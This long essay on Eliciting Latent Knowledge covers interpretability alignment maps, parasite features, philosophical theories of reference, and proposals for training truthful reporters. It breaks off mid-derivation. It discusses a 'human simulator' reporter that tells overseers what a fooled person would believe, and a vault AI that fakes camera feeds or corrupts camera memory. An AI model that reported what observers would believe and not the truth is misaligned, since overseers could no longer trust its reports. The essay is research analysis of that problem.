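The output is 0 when a equals b and 0.01 when they differ, so 0 means "yes". The proposed alignment assigns B₁ to the block {h₁, h₂}, with the rule that B₁ is 1 when h₁ equals h₂. It assigns B₂ to {h₃, h₄} in the same way.

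Take the base input (1, 1, 0, 0), for which both pairs match and the answer is "yes". Copying the first pair's units from a source whose first pair differs should turn the answer to "no":

| First pair in the source | Units copied | h₁, h₂ after the swap | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | h₁ and h₂ | 1, 0 | no | no |
| 0, 1 | h₁ and h₂ | 0, 1 | no | no |
| 0, 1 | h₁ only | 0, 0 | yes | no |

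The last row shows that h₁ alone doesn't represent whether the first pair matches, although it carries some information about the match. The block {h₁, h₂} passes for all 256 combinations of base and source. The block can also be wrong. If someone sets it to "differ" while the inputs match, the network gives the wrong answer.

#### The diamond and the picture both pass

In the two-latent example, suppose the predictor computes a third quantity s, which is 1 when either d (the diamond) or k (a fake feed) is 1, and forecasts a diamond on the screen when s is 1. The owner's algorithm has one variable for the diamond and a rule that the screen shows a diamond when the diamond is there.

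If k is 0 in every available input, copying either d or s from one run to another changes the forecast exactly as the algorithm requires. The tests therefore don't settle whether "diamond" should be matched to the diamond or to the picture.

An owner who stages a fake can run a better test. If the algorithm has a second variable, k, for fakery, and k is 1 in the base, then setting d to 0 should leave the diamond on the screen. Setting d to 0 does leave it there, but setting s to 0 removes it, so s fails the test. This result would hold for every fake that the predictor represents through k, including ones that nobody staged. Fakes that the predictor represents in some other way would need separate tests.

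### How any network can implement any algorithm

Trained networks rarely keep one concept in a neat block of units. Earlier researchers could find no such blocks in a network trained on the pairs task. Geiger and colleagues found the structure by rotating the space of a layer's activations, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of the original units.

An alignment map is a reversible function that changes coordinates in this way. An experimenter applies it to a layer's activations, swaps one or more of the new coordinates, applies the inverse map and lets the network continue. Distributed alignment search, a standard method, trains the map by gradient descent so that the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps for which the answers match.

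The choice of coordinates can change which algorithm a circuit appears to implement. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the pairs task with two inner parts. One records whether the first pair matches, but nothing later in the circuit uses this record. The other computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. If we define a new variable that is 1 when the record agrees with the final answer and 0 otherwise, it equals 1 exactly when the second pair matches. In the new coordinates, the circuit therefore has the same structure as the three-step algorithm. To set "the first pair matches" to false in these coordinates, we have to set the record to 0 and also replace the other part's rule with one that computes whether the second pair differs.

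Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if alignment maps can be as complicated as one likes, this kind of thing is always possible. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of finite texts is.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
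4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network. The definition covers only swaps whose values come from other inputs or from earlier swaps, which are the ones researchers use in practice.

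The proof constructs the map layer by layer. By the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input, so the map can compute the algorithm's value for that input, put it in one coordinate and store everything else in the others. When someone swaps that coordinate, the inverse map returns activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm now gives. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because the map computes the algorithm's values, the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output. A Gödelizer does something similar when it finds an interpretation that makes a ready-made answer true.

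This is a stronger version of an old argument. According to Geiger and colleagues, Putnam and the philosopher John Searle argued that the idea of implementing a computation is trivial if it only requires some mapping from physical states to computational states. Many philosophers replied that the mapping must also respect causes and what would happen under other conditions. The maps in the new theorem meet this requirement for all the swaps that the definition covers.

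#### Alignment with networks that can't do the task

The experiments go further than the theorem, because some of the networks don't satisfy the fifth assumption. Sutter and colleagues first trained small networks on a version of the pairs task with vectors in place of single numbers. With linear maps, accuracy for the three-step algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer used those variables by then. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

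They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, the order in which the names appear. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learned the task. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly at every stage of training.

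The maps did not always work. An algorithm that begins by copying the first input scored only about 50% with every kind of map, possibly because the maps were too small. The learned map for the language task also failed when none of the names in the test sentences had appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues describe the maps in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting and suggest that generalisation to new inputs should play a larger part in this kind of research.

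### Restricting the maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, and most researchers already use linear ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* gives some support for this restriction, since the accuracy of linear maps in the 410-million-parameter model rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this result into a formal argument for linearity. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model.

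Networks may not store everything linearly, either. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can store sequences in a form that no linear map can untangle. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. But a predictor with a messy ontology might store the diamond nonlinearly, and a rule that allowed only linear maps would then miss it altogether. One could tighten the restriction further, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does by using linear maps that never lengthen a vector, though it notes that alignments are not unique in general.

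#### Parasite features

Simple maps can also find things that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular noun and "are" after a plural one. They imagine adding a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does.

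Suppose this unit is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and another direction in the layer controls the verb. The model outputs "are" when the value along that direction is above 0 and "is" when it is below, and the value is −0.5 for both nouns. An alignment map can define a feature along the diagonal between the two directions. Copying this feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man adds 1 to both coordinates. The verb coordinate becomes 0.5, and the model outputs "are". The model never uses the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is plural, but the experiment appears to show that it does.

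Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, which combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always combine the two if the inputs are separated clearly enough, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions. In Pythia-1b, a real model with no added units, they trained a slightly extended rotation that made gender appear to control the verb.

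Their other experiment tested whether Llama-3.1-8b carries the one when it adds two-digit numbers, as an interpretability benchmark had proposed such a model might. If it does, copying the "carry" variable from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations hadn't found this variable, but the extended maps did. When the researchers deleted the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy on these sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't add this way, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

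They also found a warning sign that a feature is a parasite. For a genuine feature, such as the subject's number, ordinary inputs already lie in the region that produces the matching output. For a parasite feature, the direction that separates the inputs is perpendicular to the direction that changes the output, so inputs of both kinds lie in a region where the output stays the same.

#### Predicting new cases

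Geiger and colleagues respond differently to the triviality theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm for which some map exists, because each map gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that all such claims are explanatory. A good explanation should help predict what the system will do with new inputs, and a contrived map probably won't. For example, if a child compares pairs of faces by the three-step algorithm, one can expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too.

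They also point out that the contrived maps were hard to learn, but this was true of only one of the three algorithms in the pairs experiments. Their main point is more persuasive, because the language-task map failed on new names. They mention that one might require maps to be "natural", much as Lewis did for properties, but note that this requirement can't come from facts about control alone.

The vault's owner can't run this test on undetectable fakes, but it can still expose a map that has merely memorised its training data.

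### How researchers would choose the right interpretation

Interpretability research studies how networks compute their outputs. The ELK report asks how complex interpretations of networks will have to become, and how researchers, or the tools they build, will decide which ones are correct.

If a single neuron represented the diamond, the answers would be fairly simple. Researchers could look through the neurons by hand, or train a reporter with a strong penalty for using many of them. Either method might still pick out a neuron for "a person would think there is a diamond", but that neuron's relationships with other neurons might reveal the mistake.

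Christiano and colleagues are concerned with cases where "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the predictor's internal state. In the worst cases, the function takes more information to specify than the predictor itself. A reporter can then easily make up whatever structure the researchers hope to find. The triviality theorem later gave an extreme example, in which the map contains the entire algorithm.

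Christiano and colleagues expect researchers to choose between interpretations partly by checking that the interpretations of different parts of the network are consistent, and by judging which interpretation is less likely to have invented the concept from scratch. A complete definition of these checks would be a plausible solution to ELK, because one could train a reporter to pass them or use them to automate interpretation. Without a definition, nobody knows whether ad hoc methods will still work on more powerful models. They therefore see interpretability and the training of reporters as closely related. The main difference they see is that interpretability researchers usually study existing networks and try to scale up, while ARC starts from the worst case.

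Researchers can get some evidence about whether they have invented a feature by deleting it or checking where ordinary inputs lie. But the predictor in the earlier example computes and uses both d and s, so neither is an invention. They differ in that only the diamond sets d, while either the diamond or a fake can set s. Experiments on the network can trace causes back only as far as its inputs, which are footage and planned actions, and the diamond is one step before those.

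Geiger and colleagues set this step aside by assuming that a system's inputs and outputs already have meanings, and ask only how the states in between get their meanings. They conclude that causal role is not enough when an explanation has to cover behaviour nobody has yet observed. The right restrictions on maps may then depend on how the system learns and what the explanation is for.

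## The view that reference depends on a word's history and the questioner's purposes

Researchers who experiment on a network take the meaning of its inputs and outputs for granted. On the fourth view, that meaning comes partly from the people who use the words, so the structure of the world and the state of the network don't fully determine what a question refers to.

*ELK Thought Dump* notes that the word "left" depends on the speaker's point of view, so someone facing another way has to convert it into a word such as "west". If the owner asks whether the diamond is on the left, a reporter could know every fact about the vault and still need to know which way the owner is facing.

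The word "diamond" refers to the same thing whichever way the owner is facing. But the word has a history that connects it with certain stones, and the owner has some reason for asking about the diamond. Philosophers disagree about how much this history and purpose contribute to what the word refers to. The disagreement matters most when a speaker's beliefs are false, which is also when the owner most needs the reporter.

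### Descriptions and baptisms

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell are the usual sources for the idea that a name refers to whatever fits a description the speaker associates with it. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, David Lewis applied a similar idea to science. Suppose detectives believe that one person, whom they call Fox, came through the vault's skylight, switched off the alarm and left with the diamond. If they already understand every other word in this theory, they can replace "Fox" with x to get a condition T(x), and "Fox" refers to the one person who satisfies it. If nobody did all of these things, "Fox" refers to nothing, although Lewis also allowed a term to refer to something that comes close enough to satisfying the theory.

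This account can give the vault's owner the wrong answer. Suppose the owner knows the diamond only as "the stone on the pedestal", and a thief swaps it for a glass copy. If the copy counts as a stone, it now fits the description, so the account implies that the diamond is still in the vault.

Saul Kripke attacked description theories in *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures he gave in 1970. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that Gödel had stolen the proof from its real author, a man called Schmidt. On a description theory, those people would then be referring to Schmidt when they said "Gödel", which seems wrong. Kripke proposed instead that someone first names a thing, in a kind of baptism, and that other people pick the name up from earlier speakers, intending to use it for the same thing. On this account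 "the diamond" can still refer to the stone in the thief's bag, however little the owner knows about it.

Hilary Putnam extended the idea to substances in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He imagined a planet where the lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Nobody in 1750 could have told the two apart, but Putnam argued that "water" on Earth already referred to H₂O, because something counts as water only if it is the same liquid as the samples people here had been drinking. Two samples are the same liquid if they share their important physical properties. Putnam says that which properties are important depends on people's interests, so reference depends partly on purposes even in a theory that seems to rely only on causes.

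According to the philosopher Raatikainen, this approach was appealing because it let scientists compare two theories whose terms shared a referent, even if the terms differed in meaning. Many philosophers of science criticized it. Thomas Kuhn argued in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that chemists in 1750 took water to be essentially liquid, whereas H₂O also includes ice and steam. If one of these chemists asked whether a vault holding only a block of ice contained water, the answer would be yes on Putnam's account and no on Kuhn's.

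A baptism also leaves open which kind the speaker is naming. Someone who points at a diamond also points at a gemstone, a crystal and a piece of carbon. Brigandt (2005) argues in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change* that adding descriptions doesn't always settle this. His example is "homology", the biologist's word for the relation between structures that species inherited from a common ancestor, such as human arms and bat wings. He thinks what scientists use the concept for also helps determine what it refers to.

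### Charity and natural properties

Donald Davidson started from a speaker's whole sentences. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), the interpreter knows which sentences a speaker accepts and in what circumstances. The interpreter then applies what Davidson called the principle of charity, looking for an interpretation that makes the speaker mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson didn't think reference needed its own theory. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his attitude to reference instrumentalist, meaning that assigning referents to words is only a tool for working out when sentences are true.

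A reporter that interprets the owner's words charitably, so that as many of the owner's beliefs as possible are true, seems dangerous. When someone fakes the camera feed, the owner wrongly accepts "the diamond is in the vault." The owner would be right every time if that sentence meant "the screen shows a diamond," but that is the human simulator's interpretation.

Davidson can reply that charity applies to all of a speaker's beliefs together. The owner also believes that the diamond would scratch glass, that a thief could carry it off, and that a camera can show a diamond that isn't there. The simulator's reading would make these beliefs false or absurd. The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a related principle of humanity, under which an interpreter attributes mistakes to a speaker where anyone in the same position would make them. Anyone watching a perfect fake would wrongly believe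 that the diamond was there, so the interpreter can attribute that mistake to the owner.

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis argued that the right interpretation balances fit with the speaker's behaviour against the naturalness of the properties it assigns to words. He took naturalness to be a feature of the world, not of the speaker, and counted a property as less natural the longer its definition in terms of fundamental properties. On this view, "green" means green rather than "green if examined before the year 2100 and otherwise blue" because green is more natural, even though both fit everything speakers have done so far.

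By this standard, "a diamond or a device faking one" is a poor candidate for the meaning of "diamond". But Lewis's standard applies to properties of the world, while a preference for simple reporters applies to functions of the network. In the earlier example where the predictor stored k and u, the simplest function that fitted the training answers was the wrong one. Training a reporter by Lewis's standard would require knowing which of the predictor's quantities stood for natural properties, which is part of what ELK is meant to find out.

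### Newton's "mass" and Priestley's gas

Sometimes two things fit a term equally well. Hartry Field's example in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) is "mass" as Newton's followers used it. They held that momentum is mass times velocity, and that an object's mass is the same for every observer. In relativity, no single quantity satisfies both claims. Relativistic mass satisfies the first, but it increases with the object's speed relative to the observer. Rest mass is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity doesn't give the momentum.

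Field saw no fact that would make one of these the real referent. He proposed that "mass" partially denotes both. A sentence is then true if it is true on each assignment, false if it is false on each, and otherwise neither. Consider a particle with a rest mass of 1 kg, moving at 60% of the speed of light, so that its relativistic mass is 1.25 kg:

| The Newtonian's question | With rest mass | With relativistic mass | Answer by Field's rule |
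|---|---|---|---|
| Is its mass above 0.9 kg? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is its mass above 1.1 kg? | No | Yes | Neither |
| Is its mass above 1.3 kg? | No | No | No |

The two masses of a one-tonne car at motorway speed differ by about five billionths of a gram. The word "mass" is just as indeterminate in this case, but hardly any question about the car depends on which of the two it refers to.

Philip Kitcher took up a harder case in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978). Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance, phlogiston, and that a fire goes out once the air around it has absorbed too much. Joseph Priestley heated mercury oxide and collected a gas, now known as oxygen, in which candles burned unusually well. He called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air with its phlogiston removed.

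Kitcher argued that the phrase "dephlogisticated air" refers to different things on different occasions, depending on how the speaker came to use it and what the speaker chiefly intended. When Priestley described how it felt to breathe the gas he had collected, he was referring to oxygen. When he explained the phrase as air without the substance supposedly released by burning, it referred to nothing, because no such substance exists. Kitcher used the principle of humanity to decide what the phrase referred to each time, asking which interpretation would make sense of Priestley's words given his evidence and aims.

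*Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (2011) considers an older and a newer theory that both succeeded in some domain. It derives, under conditions it calls natural, that the terms responsible for the older theory's success correspond, within that domain, to terms of the newer one. It counts this correspondence as indirect reference and applies the result to both phlogiston and mass.

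### What to tell a believer in phlogiston

Imagine a chemist of Priestley's time who has a jar of oxygen and a burning candle, and can put two questions to a reporter. These are the answers each account seems to recommend:

| Account | "Is there dephlogisticated air in this jar?" | "Is the candle giving off phlogiston?" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact description | No, because nothing fits the description | No |
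| Closest natural fit (Lewis) | Yes, because oxygen fits most of what the chemist believes about the gas | No, unless something fits closely enough |
| Baptism and causal chain | Yes, because it is the gas people first gave the name to | No. If "phlogiston" named whatever makes things burn, it is oxygen, and the candle takes oxygen in |
| Charity (Davidson) | Yes | Yes, because chemists accept the sentence when they see something burn |
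| Kitcher | Yes if the chemist means gas of this sort, no if the chemist means air without phlogiston | No |

Most of the accounts lead to the same answer about the jar, because it contains real stuff for the phrase to refer to. Their answers about the candle rest on different reasons, and charity leads to a different answer. In the miasma case, ARC's verdict is that the AI should affirm the false theory's term when the usual cause is present, which is closer to charity than to the other accounts.

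The better answer depends on what the chemist will use it for. "Yes" tells a chemist who only wants to know whether the candle is burning normally that it is, but it would lead one who wants to bottle the phlogiston to waste a lot of time. "No" would prevent that mistake, but it might lead the first chemist to conclude that something strange has happened to the candle. If the reporter can say more than one word, it should explain that the candle is burning normally and that phlogiston doesn't exist. A planner that checks thousands of plans by asking yes-or-no questions can't use that explanation, so someone has to decide in advance how its questions should be interpreted.

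### Following a feature from its birth

The essay that introduced Gödelizers agrees with Kripke and applies his idea to the predictor. Astronomers gave Neptune its name in 1846, and the word refers to that planet partly because later speakers learned it from earlier ones. The author thinks that looking only at the finished network makes translation much harder, and that it would be better to find each of the predictor's terms at its "birth and baptism" and follow it from there.

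The proposal builds on another one in the same essay, which is to train the reporter on the judgements of interpretability experts. For each piece of the network, the reporter would receive:

- the current values of its parameters, and its activations on various inputs;
- its earlier states, with the reporter's own earlier interpretations of them;
- the data the predictor has just seen, and the data it will see next.

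Designers would arrange the predictor's training to make the births of new terms easier to spot. If a batch of training data is about cats, a new circuit that appears during it probably has something to do with cats. The author hopes people could understand the whole network while it is small and keep up as it grows. The plan is weakest when the network suddenly reorganises and many terms change at once, as in a scientific revolution.

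A feature's history would rule out some bad dictionaries, since a feature that formed while the predictor was learning about kitchens is a poor candidate for "diamond". But the proposal has the same difficulty as pointing. If a feature forms on untampered footage of the vault, every frame that shapes it contains a picture of a diamond, and a real diamond is present each time. Training keeps the feature because it improves forecasts of the picture, so if anything its history suggests that it refers to the picture rather than to the diamond. A designer could include footage of failed fakes from the start, but this would help only with fakes people know how to make.

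The meaning of a term can also change. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, until Marco Polo misunderstood it and applied it to the island. No one meant to change the referent. In the same way, a feature that tracked the diamond early in training might later track the picture, so recording what it first tracked isn't enough. Somebody has to check what it tracks at each stage, using labels that people can trust.

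Despite the analogy, a feature's history also differs from a word's. Kripke's chain depends on each speaker intending to use the name as others do, and nothing similar connects one training step to the next. The history of the English word "diamond" explains why the owner's question is about stones and not eggs. A feature's history is separate evidence about what the feature tracks, and translating the question into the model's features requires both histories.

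### An altruist asks about souls

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* imagines meeting an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. One could explain that "soul" isn't quite the right idea and introduce theories of moral status, but the altruist might well walk away. Or one could work out why the altruist is asking and answer yes or no. If the altruist asks more questions, one can keep translating them or gradually steer the altruist towards better concepts.

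On the exact-description account, the answer is probably no, since the altruist would describe an immaterial, immortal part. The altruist would then eat meat for a bad reason. "Yes" gives better guidance if animals can suffer and the altruist cares about suffering. But if a grieving child asks the same question to find out whether the family dog is in heaven, "yes" conveys something quite different. This is the strongest example for the role of purposes, because the animals and the words are the same in both cases.

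Readers of the post questioned whether modern people are in any position to correct the altruist. One thought moral status was about as confused an idea as the soul. Another replied that paradigm shifts have become rarer, which suggests that present concepts fit the world fairly well. Someone objected that a theory can predict successfully without being right about what exists, and that physicists were very satisfied with their theories just before 1900. This matters for ELK because some of the overseers' most important words might refer to nothing in a strong predictor's model of the world, just as "phlogiston" refers to nothing in modern chemistry.

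A model also learns each concept only as precisely as its training requires. The post is mainly about designers who find a model's concept of, say, "what the user intends" and make it the model's goal. This may work for a while, but as the model learns more, the concept can develop in several directions, and nothing in the original concept determines which. One reader proposed choosing actions by how well they do under whichever possible reading of the concept is worst for them. This version of Field's decision rule doesn't require guessing which reading is right. Another reader expected the number of readings to grow very quickly.

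The essay with the birth-and-baptism proposal contains a similar rule for reporters. In 1763 nobody knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose an owner from that year keeps a lump of jadeite in a vault, and a plan would turn it into nephrite. In the owner's own terms, the answer to "Is the jade still in the vault?" would be yes. The proposed reporter would also check the answer under each way the owner might later refine the word. The answer is no if "jade" comes to mean only jadeite, and yes if it means either mineral. When the readings differ widely, the reporter still answers but warns that its answer leaves out something beyond the owner's understanding.

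The author advises against letting the reporter itself adopt the refined meaning. Suppose people don't distinguish moonshine from water and call both "water", and a robber replaces their bottle of moonshine with H₂O. A reporter using a more scientific vocabulary would tell them that the bottle of water was still there. The author also fears that as the predictor became more advanced, the reporter would attach warnings to more and more of its answers, and that people who refused every plan that came with a warning would lose most of the predictor's benefit.

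### Can factual answers carry a concept to new cases?

Robert Miles argues in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* that factual answers alone can't teach an AI to apply a human concept far beyond the cases in the data. ELK tries to avoid teaching an AI what people value by teaching it their concepts, using only factual questions such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal. But people revise their concepts when they meet something sufficiently new, and how they revise them depends on what they value.

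Miles based this argument on conversations with Alex Flint and others, and mentioned that Flint was working towards a proof of related claims. The argument tries to show that a certain kind of automatic translator could do too much. Let C be the cases in which a question has a true answer, and let E be the easy cases, which people can recognise and answer without error. The translator receives answers from E and a predictor whose computation contains the information it needs. It must return a reporter that never outputs "yes" when the true answer is no, and that correctly outputs "yes" in at least one case outside E.

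1. Suppose such a translator exists.
2. Its new yes answers are all correct, so people can add those cases to E and run it again with another predictor.
3. Suppose that, as long as E doesn't cover C, people can always find a predictor with the information for the next step.
4. Then the process has nowhere to stop short of C, and a few easy answers can grow into an answer for every case.
5. In some of those cases people would have to revise the concept, and the right revision depends on their purposes.
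6. The original answers contained no information about their purposes.
7. So it is hard to see how the translator could exist.

A paragliding event illustrates the fifth step. The organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, but then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. It was a fact that the pilot lacked the licence, but the organisers still had to choose how to classify them, and they did so according to what the distinction was for.

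The authors believed that the translator was impossible but didn't claim to have proved it. They also believed that a translator that stopped early would face the same problem, because it would have to recognise when people would want to revise their concepts.

#### Gaps in the argument

The fourth step doesn't follow as it stands. One reader gave the example of a program that decides whether articles are about astrology, where each round of improvement lets it ignore one more blank space at the end of an article. Every round adds new cases, but the process only approaches a program that ignores all trailing spaces. The authors accepted that they might need a stronger assumption, such as a minimum share of the remaining cases that each round must settle. If that share were a tenth, fewer than 1% of the cases would remain after 44 rounds.

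The second step works only if every added answer is correct. If each answer had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that 5,000 of them were all correct would be less than 1%. One suggested remedy was to accept only the answers on which several reporters agree, each using a different kind of sensor. A reader replied that the reporters could all make the same mistakes.

Several readers thought that repetition was a distraction, since processing the same evidence again can't add to it. The authors agreed that repetition adds no evidence, but answered that the rounds might be stages in working out what the first answers already implied, so the open question is how much those answers imply.

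The most damaging objection concerns C, which in the first four steps contains only cases where the question has a definite answer. The fifth step needs cases where the answer depends on how people choose to revise their words, and the original definition excludes many of these. A translator could therefore answer every case in C without settling any of the excluded ones. Another reader added that the reporter could call the excluded cases ambiguous, and a planner could look for plans under which the diamond is unambiguously safe.

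The authors replied that even recognising ambiguity takes knowledge of people's purposes. They imagined a surgical plan that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer use ordinary food. Moving or turning the dog is harmless, and so is making a mirror image of a diamond. A reporter trained only on ordinary dogs and diamonds would have no obvious basis for treating the mirroring of the dog differently from these harmless changes.

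This example proves less than it seems to. It is a fact about chemistry that the dog will starve, and the predictor may well represent that fact. The questioner's purposes contribute only the link between starving and "healthy", a word that already includes a judgement about how an animal ought to be. The authors acknowledge that "Will the dog be able to eat?" gets a definite no, but they worry that nobody would think to ask it.

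The sixth step is also too strong. If people answer yes wherever the diamond sits in the room and whichever way it faces, their answers show that they don't care about its position or direction. Factual labels always contain some information of this kind about what people ignore. They contain much less about changes that nobody has seen, so the argument still has some force for those changes.

### Where purposes make a difference

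Three people might ask whether the diamond is in the vault for different reasons. An heir wants the very stone a grandmother wore, a lender wants security for a loan, and a chemist wants to know where some carbon is. The table gives the answer each of them needs:

| What happens | Heir: the same stone | Lender: a gem worth as much | Chemist: the same carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the picture | No | No | No |
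| The AI moves the diamond across the room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief swaps it for another diamond of equal value | No | Yes | No |
| A machine grinds it to dust and leaves the dust there | No | No | Yes |

In the first two cases, the reporter doesn't need to know who is asking. ELK's central example, the stolen diamond, is this kind of case, which supports Christiano and colleagues' decision to start with it. In the last two cases, the reporter needs to know the questioner's purpose or be given a more exact question.

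Even the first row assumes something about the questioner, because it leaves out the reading "the screen shows a diamond", which would give yes. A film director who asks whether the diamond is still in the shot wants that reading. Here, the owner's ordinary use of the word and the history behind it are enough to rule that reading out, so excluding it takes far less than a theory of what the owner values. Christiano and colleagues exclude it by stipulation when they require the question to be unambiguously about the stone. An engineer would have to find a way to give the reporter the same information.

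Those who think facts and values are separable can therefore concede that purposes influence which question a person asks and how precisely they ask it. But once the heir asks for the same stone, the answer depends only on where the stone is. The same reply works for pilots, since the organisers can ask separately whether someone holds a licence and whether they have experience. It works less well for "soul", because the altruist would first need to learn a better question to ask.

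The questioner's purposes may also affect what counts as the predictor's knowledge. A reader of *ELK Thought Dump* observed that people use "know" differently in different contexts, so a reporter would have to understand which kind of knowledge the questioner wants. The author agreed about ordinary language but thought the question for ELK was which kind of knowledge matters for reducing risk, and wasn't sure of the answer.

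A reporter with no information about the questioner's purposes could still be safe if it refused to answer whenever the possible readings of a question disagree. But it would need a list of those readings, and if the list were too long, it would refuse too often to be useful. For example, if "the diamond facing north" counts as a possible reading of "the diamond", the reporter has to refuse whenever someone turns the diamond around.

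## Can better data or a training rule select the intended referent?

Even if the owner makes the question so exact that it can only be about one stone and one pedestal, they still need a reporter that answers it, rather than one that reports what a person watching the footage would believe. The owner can adjust the labelled examples and the rule by which training chooses among the many reporters that fit those examples equally well.

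Someone who thinks purposes fix reference will expect that factual labels can't select the intended referent on their own, but someone who thinks the world's own structure fixes it may expect a preference for simplicity to succeed. In 2021, ARC hoped to find a combination of data and training rule that works for any predictor. ELK remains open because each proposal either has a known counterexample or depends on a step that nobody can yet carry out.

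### Labels from people who know more

Christiano and colleagues first try to improve the labels. In one proposal, a person runs the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the footage. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the feed is genuine. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the training example wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

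But a reporter could simulate a more thorough observer, who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter would miss flaw 9 only if the predictor had missed it too, and then the direct translator would also answer wrongly. So no training example favours the translator. The two reporters give different answers later, when the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory using some fact about transistors that no person knows. No search through the human world model can find this attack, because the model has no variable for it.

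The natural remedy is to teach people about transistors. AI assistants could do the science and explain the results to people, who could then use what they learned to run the vault and label the footage. Several methods for training such assistants break a task into pieces small enough for a person to judge. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that these methods work and that the assistants are honest.

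Their counterexample is that explaining the predictor's knowledge to people may take far more computation than gradient descent used to acquire it. They compare training a stronger successor to AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the predictor. Within that limit, people may never learn some of what the predictor knows. A builder could answer this by showing that people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can, using a similar amount of computation, but Christiano and colleagues didn't see how to show this.

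The third proposal, imitative generalization, has people adopt what gradient descent would find:

1. Consider the changes that people could make to their own Bayes net.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts people would make after each change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable.

If this works, people get a world model as good as the predictor's and can label footage that would have fooled them before. But the best net for forecasting footage may contain no node for "diamond" or "robber". It might instead contain a node with the old name that now stands for something else, which is worse if nobody notices. People would then have all the predictor's knowledge and still not know how to use it to answer a question about the diamond.

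Christiano and colleagues don't regard this as a dead end. They imagine that aliens who simulate our universe give us the code, a computer to run it and a program that turns the results into video. Working out the rules of the simulation ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, we might locate ourselves in the simulation within a few years, and the right correspondence between the code and our concepts might then seem obvious. But expecting people to recognise the correspondence isn't a training method, so ARC wants to specify how they would recognise it in any world model that a breaker might propose.

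Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 prize contest suggested two more sources of labels, which *ELK prize results* reviews. One is a series of increasingly careful evaluators, H(1) to H(N), from which the reporter might extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate H(M) for some M greater than N. That evaluator would be better than any in the training data, but a clever plan can still fool it. The other source is simulation, where the programmer knows where the diamond is. Simulations realistic enough to carry over to the real world are very hard to build by hand, and if the simulator is learned, someone would have to find how its network represents the diamond.

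### Mistakes in the labels

The discussion so far has assumed that the labels are all correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed this problem earlier in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. In his counterexample, the overseers want the model to represent an event, but it may represent their judgement of the event instead. Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially the human simulator. They read him as mostly concerned with the quality of the data and with the predictor's world model containing the overseers. Whenever an overseer mislabels an example, the simulator matches the label and the translator doesn't.

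A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose people have been fooled on a share e of the training examples, and each mismatch with a label costs one unit of loss. Training minimises the average loss plus λR, where R is a penalty on the reporter and λ sets its weight. If a simulator copies every mistake, the direct translator's total is e + λR_T and the simulator's is λR_S. Training prefers the translator only if

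λ(R_S − R_T) > e.

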